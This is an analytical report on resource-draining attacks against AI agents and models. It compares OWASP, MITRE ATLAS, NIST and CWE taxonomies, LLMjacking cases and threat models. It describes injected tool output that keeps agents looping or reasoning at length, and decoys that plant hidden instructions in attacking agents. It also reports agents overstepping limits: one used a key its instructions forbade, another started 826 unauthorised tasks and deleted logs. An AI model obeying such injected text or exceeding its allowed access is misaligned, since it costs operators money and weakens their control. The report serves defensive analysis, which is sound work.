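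The tool needs no permission beyond those the user has already granted. Across four families of models, the attack succeeded 77% of the time on average and increased resource use by about 19%. This increase is much smaller than the factors in the previous section, which helps a hijacker stay unnoticed for months. An attacker who wants to cause a large loss would instead use as much as possible before the operator intervenes.

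The victim can't easily tell the two apart. The user pays for tokens that did nothing for their task, and the invoice doesn't show whether the output was useful to anyone else. A spending cap would limit the loss from either, but a monitor that looks for extreme sessions would probably miss a 19% increase, since legitimate sessions vary by much more than that.

The difference between hijacking and waste therefore lies in the attacker's intent, which can be ambiguous. An attacker might hijack a competitor's agent partly to get free work and partly to raise the competitor's costs. The distinction still helps an analyst predict what the attacker will do next. A hijacker will usually stop if the stolen work is no longer worth the trouble of collecting, but an attacker who wants the waste itself collects nothing and so doesn't have that reason to stop.

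### When is a drain a safety matter?

A drain becomes a safety matter when it removes something people rely on to avoid harm, for longer than they can manage without it. The amount of wasted computing is a poor guide to whether a drain is a safety matter. A one-second delay can be dangerous in a moving car, even though losing an email assistant for a day is a nuisance.

*SlowTrack* (2023), by Chen Ma and colleagues, gives the clearest evidence that delay alone can be dangerous. They altered a self-driving system's camera images so that detecting and tracking objects took longer. In simulated driving with Baidu's Apollo software controlling the car, the attack caused a crash in about 95% of runs, compared with about 30% for earlier delay attacks. The experiments tested a vision system, not a language-model agent. A language-model agent that controls a robot might face comparable deadlines,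 though one that answers emails does not.

More systems with such deadlines may come to depend on agents. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), agents increasingly support mission-critical systems in critical infrastructure and defence. In *Load-Bearing* (2026), Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky argue that US critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than it can guard against the risks. Greater dependence would make a successful drain more harmful, but it is not evidence that a drain has already caused such harm.

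The harm depends as much on whether people have a fallback as on how much they rely on the agent. When a power company's agent reaches its quota, the company loses time if its staff can run the grid by hand, but the result can be a blackout if it has dismissed the people who knew how. This is the best reason for the agencies' advice to plan for reduced AI availability, and it applies equally to an ordinary outage at the provider.

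The evidence falls well short of showing that these attacks are catastrophic. The joint guidance, as gHale and 吳 report it, covers rising costs, exhausted quotas and interruptions to critical services. A large enough bill could ruin a small company, but that would be a catastrophe only for the company and its staff. To endanger society, a drain would have to stop an essential function in many places at once, for longer than the people affected could cope. Attacking one customer's quota would not do that, but overloading a provider that many essential services share might. However, the experiments that overloaded whole servers used small ones.

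A drain could more plausibly cause serious harm by helping another attack. In 2003, Crosby and Wallach found that a slow stream of traffic made an intrusion detector miss most of what passed through the network. An attacker could also try to exhaust the limited time and computing available to automated safety checks on AI systems, or a security team's token quota, especially just before a break-in. That drain might cost only a few hundred dollars, and the damage would depend on what the intruder did while nobody was watching.

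## Who would attack this way, and what has happened so far?

Security writers have suggested several reasons to drain an AI system. Stevens's *Token Torching*, a post for the security company Bitsight, mentions slowing down legitimate users, putting the victim under financial pressure and distracting its security team, but names no real attack. Whether anyone would act on such a motive depends on what the attack costs, what they would gain, and whether they could gain more by using the same access another way.

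### What would an attacker gain?

Sabotage by a competitor has a precedent in ordinary denial of service. In 2019 a British court jailed Daniel Kaye for flooding the Liberian telecoms company Lonestar with traffic, which an official at a rival firm had paid him to do. The attack interrupted Lonestar's service, giving its customers a reason to leave. Raising a rival's bill is less useful to a competitor. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the median attacked session cost about 72 cents, so adding $10,000 to a bill would take about 14,000 attacked sessions. That might hurt a start-up, but a large company would hardly notice. A saboteur would usually do better to exhaust the rival's quota or daily budget, which can cause an outage.

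Extortion is harder because the victim has to notice the attack, believe it will continue, and have no easier way to stop it than paying. Criminals have long demanded money to call off floods of traffic against websites, but the victim of a malicious tool can remove the tool, set a spending cap or ask the provider for a refund. A ransomware gang has more leverage because it may hold the only key to the victim's files. Extortion by draining makes most sense against a victim who can't find the source of the extra work, or who can't cap spending without stopping an essential service.

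Protesters don't need to make a profit, so they may be willing to spend a dollar if it costs their target enough. Someone whose website agents already visit may have to spend almost nothing. An attacker who wants to distract from a break-in also cares little about the cost ratio, since the gain comes from the break-in. However, a drain that goes unnoticed because the agent still answers correctly would distract nobody. It would help an intruder only if it used up something the defenders needed, such as a security agent's tokens.

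Free computing is the motive with the clearest payoff. Suppose a thief steals a key that can run up $10,000 of usage before its owner cancels it, and can resell that usage for 20% of the list price. Wasting the usage would mean giving up $2,000, so a saboteur would have to value the harm at more than that to prefer waste. These numbers are invented, but any market for stolen access gives thieves a reason to use or sell the access rather than waste it.

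### Stolen access to models

There is a market for stolen access to language models. Sysdig, a cloud security company, defines "LLMjacking" as the unauthorised use of cloud-hosted language models through compromised credentials, interfaces or exposed endpoints. The name is modelled on cryptojacking, in which attackers use other people's machines to mine cryptocurrency. In the attacks that Sysdig reported in 2024, according to CyberTalk, the attackers wanted to sell access to other criminals and leave the account's owner to pay the bill. Investigators also found signs of a reverse proxy, a server that can pass many customers' requests through stolen accounts.

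Attackers now search systematically for access to AI systems. Techzine reports that decoy systems recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, in a campaign that the firm Pillar Security named Operation Bizarre Bazaar. The attackers looked for exposed language models and MCP servers and sold the access they found. The session count measures how often attackers look, not how often they succeed or what victims lose. Prices are a better sign of demand, and SecurityBrief US reports that Google found the average underground price of AI-related accounts more than doubled in 2026. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), from Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, also describes attackers who pool accounts to share costs and avoid billing limits.

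Published loss figures mix estimates with actual charges. MSSP Alert gives three figures from Sysdig's 2024 research, two of them estimates of what an attack could cost. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), written with Mandiant, puts victims' fraudulent bills in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) gives the daily charges from the same research, which covered victims in finance, retail, technology and transport. Smaller victims appear in Wiggers, in *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, and in *Everyone is navigating AI security in real time* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Register.

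| Figure | What it describes | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| $46,000 a day | What one attack could have cost if nobody had noticed it | Sysdig's research, via MSSP Alert |
| $100,000 a day | An estimate of how much an attack could cost | Sysdig's research, via MSSP Alert |
| $30,000 in three hours | What one victim owed | Sysdig's research, via MSSP Alert |
| More than $100,000 in a day | Charges in some of the cases investigated | Google and Mandiant's research, via Sugue |
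| $14,000 in a day | Bill sent to a three-person agency | Wiggers |
| $10,138 in about 30 minutes | Bill reported by the chief executive of Prentus, an interview-preparation company | The Register, via *Everyone is navigating AI security in real time* |

The headline of eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Can Cost Up to $1 Million* (2026) gives a larger figure, $1 million. This is an upper limit, not an estimate of the typical loss.

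The Prentus case is one of a wave of similar cases in which the victims had done little wrong. Developers had put Google Maps keys on public web pages, as Google told them to. Google later made those keys work for Gemini models too, without clearly disclosing the change, so anyone who copied a key could run the models at its owner's expense. A developer in Sydney was charged about A$17,000 despite believing that a $250 cap was in place.

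LLMjacking is resource hijacking, because the attackers want to use the computing power. A thief who expects the owner to cancel a stolen key has reason to use it as much as possible right away, so a sudden $100,000 charge doesn't show that the attacker wanted to waste the victim's money.

### Free work from customer-service chatbots

Some people get free computing without stealing a key by asking a company's customer-service chatbot to do unrelated work, such as writing a program. *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026), a CIO.com article, reports that social media posts showed Amazon's chatbot producing code and a recipe for spaghetti bolognese. CIO.com reproduced this. Another widely shared example, from the restaurant chain Chipotle, may never have happened, as the company said the image was faked and its chatbot couldn't write code.

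Nik Kale, a security specialist quoted in the article, estimates that an ordinary question uses 200 to 300 tokens and a programming request more than 2,000. If 5% of conversations use ten times as many tokens as the rest, total use rises by 45%, and the freeloaders account for about a third of the total. The extra expense can still be small. Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 conversations a month, with 200 tokens in an ordinary one and 2,000 in a freeloader's. Even if every token cost as much as an output token from Claude Fable 5.2, the 5,000 freeloaders would cost the company $400 a month.

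The 5% is also hypothetical. Justin St-Maurice, an adviser at Info-Tech Research Group, doubts that many people would bother with company chatbots when they can use ChatGPT for free. Kale replies that free chatbots limit complex questions, while company chatbots often have no limit and run more capable models. Nader Henein of Gartner expects little financial damage, because most large organisations either pay a flat fee or run their own models. Under a flat fee, though, someone else pays for the extra work.

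Freeloaders have no reason to want the company's bill to grow. Their requests show that strangers can easily get a public chatbot to do extra work, but they are not evidence that anyone is doing this to cause harm.

### Agents that ran up bills without an attacker

Some of the largest bills attributed to agents were accidents. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, describes the best-known case, in which an agent was reconciling accounts for a global financial-services company. The agent came across a corrupted empty value and called a formatting tool, which failed. It then tried repeatedly to correct the record. In less than an hour, it made more than 15,000 calls to paid services, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live transactions. Churchill took the case from Pogorelec (2026), *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, and credits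 it to Mandiant.

By these figures, each call cost about $3.30 on average, nearly as much as the most expensive whole session in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. The agent also made more than four calls a second. A model would normally need longer than a quarter of a second to do $3.30 worth of work, so the agent probably either made many calls at once or sent some of them to other paid services. The case shows what can happen without the limits that kept the experiments to a few dollars per task.

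Churchill's claim that adversarial testing could not have caught the problem, because there was no adversary, seems too strong. Testers routinely feed damaged data to programs, and such a test might well have set off the same loop. An outsider who could get a similar record into the ledger might also have set it off. The accident is therefore evidence that an attack could work, although it doesn't show whether anyone would want to try.

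Other agents have overspent in less dramatic ways:

- The company Improvado reports that its own agents spent $1,768 overnight. They had run into an obstacle, found a working key that their instructions told them not to touch, and used it. No alert went off.
- Fortune (2026) describes a chief executive whose agent spent $1,000 in a weekend.
- OECD's *AI Agent 'OpenClaw' Causes Academic Fraud and Financial Loss Amid Security Concerns* (2026) records unexpected costs for users in China whose agents ran continuously.
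- Cross (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs*, reports that a coding agent started 826 unauthorised tasks from a single prompt. The $78,000 is an estimate, and there is reason to be cautious about it, because Cross got an important fact wrong in another case.

That other case began on May 9, 2026, when an agent asked to join DN42, a network where hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure. The agent's operator wanted an index of the network. Lan Tian (2026), a participant, reports in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* that the operator shut the agent down after 24 hours and received a bill of $6,531.30 from Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, mistakes Lan Tian for the operator but adds details about the bill. The agent rented five large machines for a job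 that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. When the deployment failed, the agent repeatedly tried again, and each attempt created more machines. Most of the bill came from these duplicates.

AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894, writing off about 71% of it. Reported bills may therefore be higher than what victims finally pay, whether the charges came from theft or an accident.

Members of the DN42 network tried to waste the agent's resources, although the overspending apparently began as an accident and people often cite it as one. The headings in Lan Tian's account include "Gaslighting the AI Agent", "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic" and "Trying LLM Tarpits Against This Agent". A tarpit is a system that traps unwanted visitors to waste their time. If Cross is right about the duplicate machines, these efforts probably added little to the bill. Still, this is a rare documented case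 of people outside a laboratory trying to drain somebody else's agent.

### Drains built as defences

The DN42 members were using a method that website owners had already used against crawlers. In March 2025 Cloudflare, a company that protects and delivers websites, introduced AI Labyrinth. When it detects a crawler that ignores a site's rules, it can lead the crawler through a series of AI-generated pages instead of blocking it. Human visitors don't see the links to these pages. Cloudflare said it wanted to slow these crawlers down and waste their resources. The pages also help identify crawlers, since a person is unlikely to follow several links into irrelevant text.

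Independent developers have made harsher versions. Nepenthes, released in January 2025, generates an endless set of slow-loading pages that link to one another. Its documentation describes it as deliberately malicious. However, it may not use more of the crawler's resources than the website's, because the website has to generate and send the pages, while a crawler uses few resources waiting for them. Cloudflare reduces its own costs by generating its pages in advance.

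*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a defense that uses the same idea against AI agents that try to break into computers. Mantis sets up decoy services that look vulnerable. When an attacking agent connects to one, the decoy's reply contains hidden instructions that can send the agent exploring an endless set of fake directories or trick it into exposing the attacker's own machine. The researchers reported that Mantis was more than 95% effective against automated attacks.

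These are the clearest cases of deliberate draining on record, because the systems' builders said they wanted to waste someone else's resources. They fit the definition of a cost-based attack, even though many readers will sympathise with the defenders. But they give only limited support to worries about agents. AI Labyrinth and Nepenthes are in real use, but their main targets are crawlers, which may download a page without asking a language model to read it. In that case, they may waste mostly bandwidth and time, with no token bill. Mantis targets agents, but the evidence for it comes from experiments. DN42 involved a real agent and a real bill, but the attempts to drain it were improvised and their effect is unknown.

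Defensive drains also make protest more plausible as a motive. Some website owners choose to trap crawlers in tarpits rather than simply block them, even though they gain little from wasting a crawler's time, apart from some relief if it stops crawling. As people send agents to browse for them, the same traps could drain users who have done nothing to the website's owner.

### How much does the lack of reported attacks prove?

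There is little evidence of malicious drains on AI systems. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, labels each technique on a scale from "Feasible" (it could work) through "Demonstrated" to "Realized" (it has happened). In the July 2026 version, deliberately raising a victim's costs is only "Feasible", as are its three subtypes, including the one for agents. Overloading an AI service is "Demonstrated", while copying a model through its public interface and poisoning training data are both "Realized".

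The labels only roughly reflect the evidence. MITRE rates resource-intensive queries as only "Feasible", even though Shumailov and colleagues slowed down a live commercial translator in the research on sponge examples that it cites. The low rating is still consistent with the absence of a well-documented criminal case.

In August 2026, OWASP moved unbounded consumption from tenth to sixth on its list of risks for language model applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP attributed the rise to the resources and costs needed to tackle the problem. The ranking isn't a count of attacks, because prompt injection came first but would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. The rise therefore shows that practitioners are more concerned about runaway consumption, but accidents and stolen keys could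 explain that concern without anyone deliberately wasting resources.

Research on attacks doesn't fill the gap either. In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they estimate neither how common these attacks are nor what incentives attackers have. By contrast, *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. That count covers many kinds of damage, so it can't be compared directly with the number of drains, but it shows that investigators can find many accidents.

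The best reply is that drains are hard to notice and victims seldom report them. Wiggers's article for InfoQ (2026) explains that AWS logs a model call within minutes, but the cost appears in the billing data about a day later. A company that watches only its spending may therefore learn of an attack after it has ended. Slow drains are even harder to notice. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot*, points out that a small share of expensive conversations gradually raises the cost per session, with no spike to trigger an alert.

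Victims may also mistake an attack for a fault. If a malicious tool kept an agent checking the same thing for hours, an investigator might reasonably blame bad tool design or an error by the agent. Some recorded accidents could have been attacks of this kind, though nothing published about them suggests it.

OWASP argues that fewer successful prompt injection attacks reach public databases because security teams work hard to stop them. This argument doesn't apply well to drain attacks. If many companies have no effective limit on their agents' spending, effective defences can't explain why so few drain attacks have come to light.

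The reply is convincing for small drains but much less convincing for large ones. A company that receives an unexpected bill for $100,000 has a strong reason to find out what happened, if only to ask for a refund. Victims of LLMjacking have done this, some publicly, and investigators have traced the charges to stolen credentials. If large deliberate drains were common, investigations like these should have found at least a few. By contrast, a company may never investigate an attack that adds 5% to its monthly bill.

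## What do existing taxonomies cover?

The categories in a taxonomy affect what people count. If a company classifies its incidents with a list that has no entry for wasted computing, it will record a drain as something else or leave it out. Security organisations and researchers have published several lists with such an entry, but they use different names for it and sort attacks by different features. Five cases help to compare them:

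- **Long reasoning:** an attacker's text makes a model reason at great length before it gives a correct answer.
- **Looping tool:** a tool that the operator has approved keeps an agent calling it.
- **Stolen key:** a thief runs models on someone else's account and resells the access.
- **Exhausted quota:** needless work uses up a team's weekly allowance on a flat-fee plan. The team's assistant stops working, but the bill doesn't change.
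- **Flooded reviewers:** an attacker sends more plausible reports or approval requests than people have time to check.

### OWASP's entry for language model applications

OWASP's best-known AI list ranks ten risks for applications built on language models. Most of the entries describe a weakness in the application. The fourth entry in the 2023 edition, *LLM04*, is titled "Model Denial of Service". It describes an attacker who uses an exceptionally large amount of resources, which slows the service for everyone. From the start, the entry also included higher costs, but only as a possible side effect. Four of its six examples involve the context window. In one, the attacker repeatedly sends more text than the model can take in at once.

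The 2023 entry also includes an early version of an attack on an agent. A tool that runs on a language model, collecting information to answer a harmless question, finds text on a web page that leads it to request many more pages. In another scenario, taken from a real incident at the software company Sourcegraph, an intruder used a leaked administrator token to change the limits on how many requests people could make.

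For the 2025 edition, OWASP renamed the entry "Unbounded Consumption" and ranked it tenth. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* lists denial of wallet as a separate example. According to OWASP, attacks that disrupt a service, drain its owner's money or copy its model "all depend on a common class of security vulnerability". The vulnerability is that the application lets users run the model too often, without control.

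This claim is about a shared weakness, and the attacks it covers have quite different aims. Someone who wants to copy a model sends it many questions and trains another model on the answers, but would gladly send fewer if that were enough. On a pay-per-use service they also pay for every question, so the provider may profit from the calls. Model theft had a separate entry in the 2023 list but has none in the 2025 list.

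The defences against draining a system's resources and against copying its model overlap only partly. A limit on requests per user slows down both attacks. OWASP also recommends hiding the probabilities that the model assigns to each token, and watermarking its output so that the owner can detect unauthorised use, but neither measure would reduce the bill from a draining attack.

The 2025 revision gave more space to money and less to agents. It dropped the web page scenario and an example about filling an agent's queue with tasks, but kept the advice to limit queued actions. The new definition refers to what users do, but in a looping-tool attack the user may have made one ordinary request.

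OWASP (2026) published the next edition on August 3, 2026, with unbounded consumption in sixth place. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an analysis by a security software vendor, describes the revised entry as a shift from denial of service to cost asymmetry. The 2025 entry already treated financial loss as a separate harm, so this description fits the change since 2023 better than the change since 2025. The new entry covers "disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost" to the attacker, who may use crafted prompts, stolen credentials or manipulated workflows. Invicti adds that reasoning models and chains of tools connected through MCP multiply the cost of a single input, so agents are back in the entry.

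The new rank depends mainly on opinion, since practitioners' votes make up three quarters of an entry's score and incident data one quarter.

### OWASP's lists for agents

The 2026 edition distinguishes a model that is one component of an application from a model that acts through tools and memory. For models that act, OWASP has a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025. Invicti notes that the unbounded consumption entry refers readers to that list. None of its ten headings is about using too many resources, so a reader trying to classify a looping tool would probably have to choose tool misuse.

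An older and longer OWASP catalogue, *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations* (2025), fits these attacks better. Its "Resource Overload" threat covers attacks on an agent's computing power, memory and capacity to provide a service. A separate threat, "Overwhelming Human in the Loop", covers attacks that give the people supervising an agent more to check than they have attention for. OWASP thus recognised human attention as a target, but it is more concerned that an overwhelmed supervisor may approve something dangerous than that they lose hours of work.

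Another OWASP project groups attacks by how they reach the system. Its *2. Input threats* lists "AI Resource exhaustion" with prompt injection and the extraction of sensitive data, as attacks that arrive through a deployed system's inputs. OWASP therefore has at least three names for roughly the same problem: unbounded consumption, resource overload and resource exhaustion.

OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) maps 51 vulnerabilities from four OWASP lists to controls in 25 frameworks. The mapping helps organisations find related advice, but linked entries don't necessarily cover the same cases.

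### Cost harvesting in MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS sorts attacks by what the attacker does. Its name for deliberately raising a victim's costs is "Cost Harvesting". MITRE created this technique in 2021 and added three sub-techniques in March 2026:

- **Excessive Queries** are very large numbers of ordinary requests.
- **Resource-Intensive Queries** are fewer requests that each need a lot of computing, such as sponge examples or prompts that require complex reasoning.
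- **Agentic Resource Consumption** means pushing an agent into needless tool calls, or into loops in which it keeps delegating tasks to itself.

The first two names describe how the attacker divides up the work, while the last describes the kind of system under attack, so some attacks fit two categories. An OverThink decoy makes a model reason at length, which suggests a resource-intensive query. But it reaches the model through material an agent reads, which suggests agentic consumption, even though the agent may make no extra tool calls.

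ATLAS has a separate technique called "Denial of AI Service", in which an attacker sends a flood of requests to slow down or stop a service. It overlaps with cost harvesting. MITRE includes inputs crafted to need "heavy amounts of useless compute" under denial of service, which could equally describe a resource-intensive query, and lists delays, refused requests and complete outages among the effects of cost harvesting. It defines excessive queries as meant both to overwhelm the system and to raise its costs.

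Cost harvesting and denial of service differ mainly in the attacker's intent, which a victim often can't see. If an investigator infers intent from the result, the label depends on which limit the attack reaches first. The same attack would count as cost harvesting at a company with no spending cap and as denial of service at a company with a low one.

The overlap can also inflate statistics. Suppose a company records 100 attacks, of which 40 only raised its bill, 30 only slowed its service and 30 did both. If it counts each technique separately, it will report 70 cases of cost harvesting and 60 of denial of service, or 130 in total. OWASP's cross-references don't resolve this, because *LLM10:2025 無制限の消費 (Unbounded Consumption)*, the Japanese translation of its 2025 entry, links to both ATLAS techniques, as well as to one for extracting information through a model's interface.

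MITRE distinguishes cost harvesting more clearly from resource hijacking. ATLAS therefore covers stolen keys elsewhere, at earlier stages of an attack. "Unsecured Credentials" covers finding the key, and "Cloud Service Discovery", which cites Sysdig's research on LLMjacking, covers checking which models the key gives access to. Resource hijacking has an entry in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems.

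ATLAS also has a technique for wasting people's time, called "Spamming AI System with Chaff Data". An attacker causes so many false detections that analysts spend their time reviewing and correcting them. The description also covers agents, which an attacker can flood with minor events or with actions that need a person's approval. In two other techniques, waste is a by-product, because the owner spends time and money repairing a degraded model or a corrupted dataset.

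At least five ATLAS techniques thus involve wasted resources, but no category groups them. The links to defences are also incomplete. D3FEND, MITRE's related catalogue of defences, connects attacks to countermeasures through artifacts, which are files, messages and other digital objects. Its page for the technique, *Cost Harvesting*, has no artifacts yet, so it shows no countermeasures either.

### NIST's objectives and MITRE's software weaknesses

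*Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, sorts attacks partly by whether the attacker aims to undermine a system's availability, its integrity or the privacy of its data. For generative AI, it adds misuse of the system. Attacks that raise energy use or delay come under availability, as do attacks that corrupt a model's training until its answers are useless. NIST also describes hidden instructions that make a model carry out a slow task before it answers, similar to the cases of long reasoning and the looping tool.

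None of these objectives is to cost the victim money, so NIST's scheme covers the attack method but not a purely financial loss.

By contrast, MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses, CWE, leaves out the attacker. OWASP's 2025 entry refers to uncontrolled resource consumption (CWE-400), a broad category that includes asymmetric consumption (CWE-405). More specific entries cover software that allocates resources without a limit (CWE-770) or repeats an operation too many times (CWE-834). The closest match for a drained battery is CWE-920, which covers products that fail to restrict their power use when their power supply can't replenish itself automatically.

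CWE classifies flaws, so it doesn't distinguish accidents from attacks. The flaw that let an agent make 15,000 paid calls over one corrupted record would get the same entry whether or not somebody had planted the record. This helps whoever has to fix the host, but it is less useful when no part of the system is obviously faulty. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, the tool returned accurate output, the agent followed the request, and a limit of 200 turns might be reasonable for some legitimate tasks.

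### Schemes from the research literature

The survey of resource consumption by Zhang and colleagues sorts attacks by how the model's output behaves. It distinguishes overthinking, where the output stays on task and ends normally, from unbounded drift, where it does not. When overthinking turns into drift, the survey classifies the case by what mainly keeps the output going.

This works well for a single call, but an agent can go wrong between calls. In the truthful-tool attack, each message the agent writes is short, relevant and complete, so no single output looks excessive. But the task runs until it reaches the turn limit. The survey's description of drift includes "self-reinforcing interaction chains", which could cover this case, but the user did ask the agent to check whether a directory has finished updating. The survey sorts attacks on text, reasoning and image models into the two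 regimes, but it doesn't sort its examples of attacks on agents.

Those examples include the hijacking attack LeechHijack. The survey covers consumption regardless of its purpose, so it groups hijacking and waste together, while MITRE separates them.

*Persistent Billable State*, by a different group of Zhang and colleagues, has a narrower subject and a more detailed scheme. It classifies attacks by the attacker's lever (context, output or steps) and by how the payload, the content that the malicious tool returns, changes during the attack. The payload can stay fixed; it can vary or arrive in pieces regardless of what the agent does; or it can change over time, following a schedule or the attacker's observations of the agent.

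Together the axes allow nine combinations. The payload axis describes how an attack keeps a session alive, which the other schemes do not. It is also useful in practice, because a filter that recognises one fixed payload may miss one that changes in response to each request.

The scheme covers only approved remote tools. Zhang and colleagues exclude attackers who hold the victim's model-provider credentials or can run code on the victim's machine. They also study agents whose work is billed, so the scheme only loosely fits attacks that drain a flat-fee quota.

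### An audit of what researchers test

In *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks used a taxonomy to find which attacks the standard tests leave out. They had a language model extract every mention of an attack from 932 papers, then reduced the 6,366 mentions to 2,521 distinct attacks and sorted these into 507 types.

Iyer and colleagues then placed the types in a grid with four rows and six columns. The rows are the attacker's targets, taken from STRIDE, a widely used list of threats: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. They left out spoofing and repudiation because they considered them irrelevant to attacks made through a model's inputs. The columns are the defences an attack gets around, such as input filters or the model's safety training.

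Cost-based attacks belong in the "Service Disruption" row, which contains 27 of the 507 types, or about 5%. Thirteen of the 27 manipulate the model's instructions, seven exploit its internal workings, and four hide instructions in outside content. The other three use persuasion or disguised text.

None of the six public benchmarks in the audit tests anything in this row. The two for agents, InjecAgent (1,054 test cases) and AgentDojo (629), test whether hidden instructions can make an agent misuse its tools or leak information. An agent could therefore get a perfect score on both and still spend a hundred times more than it should when a malicious tool returns incomplete answers.

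The audit covered only six benchmarks, and others partly fill the gap. The audit's reference list includes BenchOverflow (2026), which measures excessive output from plain-text prompts. Zhang and colleagues have since built DoW-Bench to measure how much a malicious tool can add to an agent's bill.

The audit is less convincing on how fast the field is growing. Iyer and colleagues give service disruption a novelty rate of 34%, compared with 22% for jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules), and take this as a sign of rapid growth. But they divide the number of new attacks by the number of mentions, and papers mention well-known jailbreaks repeatedly, which lowers the jailbreaking rate. Dividing by distinct attacks instead gives 47% for jailbreaking and 45% for service disruption, the lowest rate of the five attack categories. The original figures may show only that researchers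 seldom mention each other's resource attacks.

The columns suit attacks that make a model break its rules better than they suit attacks that waste its time. None of the six defences is a limit on spending, time or the number of steps. An attacker with a truthful tool and an ordinary request doesn't need to defeat a safety filter, so the grid has no good column for this attack. It also can't show that the attack worked because a budget was missing.

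Iyer and colleagues also divide service disruption into computational exhaustion, functional degradation and denial of wallet. The first and last can overlap, because a decoy problem on a pay-per-use service can both tie up the machines and run up the bill. They advise reporting tokens, delay and cost together, which avoids this difficulty because anyone with those records could classify the results as they needed.

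### The five cases in every scheme

The table applies each scheme's definitions to the five cases. Few schemes discuss all five by name, so some placements are a matter of judgement.

| Scheme and what it sorts by | Long reasoning | Looping tool | Stolen key | Exhausted quota | Flooded reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's 2026 list: weakness in an application | Unbounded consumption | Unbounded consumption or excessive agency | Unbounded consumption | Unbounded consumption | No place |
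| OWASP's 2025 agent threats: threat to an agent | Resource overload | Resource overload or tool misuse | Identity spoofing, at a stretch | Resource overload | Overwhelming human in the loop |
| MITRE's ATLAS: attacker's technique | Cost harvesting or denial of AI service | Cost harvesting | Unsecured credentials, but not cost harvesting | Denial of AI service or cost harvesting | Chaff data |
| NIST AI 100-2: attacker's objective | Availability | Availability | No clear place | Availability | No place |
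| CWE: flaw in software | Uncontrolled resource consumption | Excessive iteration or a missing limit | Poorly protected credentials | Missing limit | Missing limit on submissions |
| Survey by Zhang and colleagues: behaviour of the output | Overthinking | Unclear | No place | Depends on how the tokens were used | No place |
| *Persistent Billable State* by Zhang and colleagues: lever and payload | More output, if a tool's answer causes it | More steps | Excluded | Any lever, if the quota counts as a budget | No place |
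| Iyer and colleagues: target and defence avoided | Service disruption | Service disruption | No place | Service disruption | No place |

The schemes are most consistent on long reasoning, which all eight can classify in some form. Researchers have also studied this case longest, since it developed from sponge examples.

The taxonomies disagree most about stolen credentials. Invicti's account of the 2026 OWASP entry includes them because the thief spends almost nothing and the owner receives a large bill. MITRE excludes them from cost harvesting because the thief wants the computing and has no particular wish to harm the owner. Both decisions are consistent with how each scheme classifies attacks, but they change which incidents count as evidence. Unbounded consumption, as OWASP defines it, has already caused large losses, while cost harvesting, as MITRE defines it, has yet to happen outside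 the laboratory.

MITRE's boundary is more useful for deciding whether anyone tries to waste a victim's resources, while OWASP's is better for an operator choosing a spending limit, since a limit works against both thieves and saboteurs.

How the exhausted quota is classified can depend on who counts as the victim. MITRE defines cost harvesting by financial harm to the victim. A subscriber on a flat-fee plan loses access but pays nothing extra, so the attack looks like denial of service. It looks like cost harvesting if the victim is the provider, which keeps its access but does unpaid work. ATLAS has no rule for choosing between them. The problem doesn't arise in other schemes because they record only the outage or only its cause, so their labels don't show who paid or which limit was reached first. None of the eight schemes has a separate category for denial of tokens.

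Only two schemes, OWASP's agent threats and ATLAS, properly cover the case of the flooded reviewers. The CWE entry describes the missing limit on submissions, but not the people who have to read them. Most of the other schemes don't cover the case because they classify attacks on models, and a person who checks reports isn't part of the model.

Even the two schemes that include reviewers require an AI system on the victim's side. OWASP's covers people who supervise an agent, and MITRE's covers junk data sent to an AI system or agent. The curl maintainers had no such system, so if someone had deliberately sent them AI-written reports to exhaust the team, neither scheme would have had a category for the attack.

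## What threat model would cover the whole class?

A threat model should state how the attacker reaches the system, what they can do, what they know, what they want and what resources the attack requires. It should also state what the defender can rely on, including which parts of the system they still control.

These details determine how widely a result applies. Suppose a host stops every task once it has spent $1. An attacker who can only edit a web page can waste about $1 each time an agent reads it. An attacker who can also start tasks can waste $1 as often as they like, and one who can edit the host's settings can remove the cap.

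### Four published threat models

Researchers have mostly modelled one attacker at a time, and Zhang and colleagues complain in their survey that the assumptions behind these models are inconsistent. Of the four models compared here, three come from studies of attacks or flaws. The fourth comes from a defence, *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which gives each part of an agent's task a token budget that the agent can't renew.

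| Threat model | What the attacker controls | What the model excludes | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang and colleagues | Results from a remote tool that the operator has already approved | Stolen keys, code running on the victim's machine, changes to the task or budget | Operator |
| *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen and colleagues | Tool results, documents, database records and error messages | Changes to the host, its budgets or its record of spending | User or operator |
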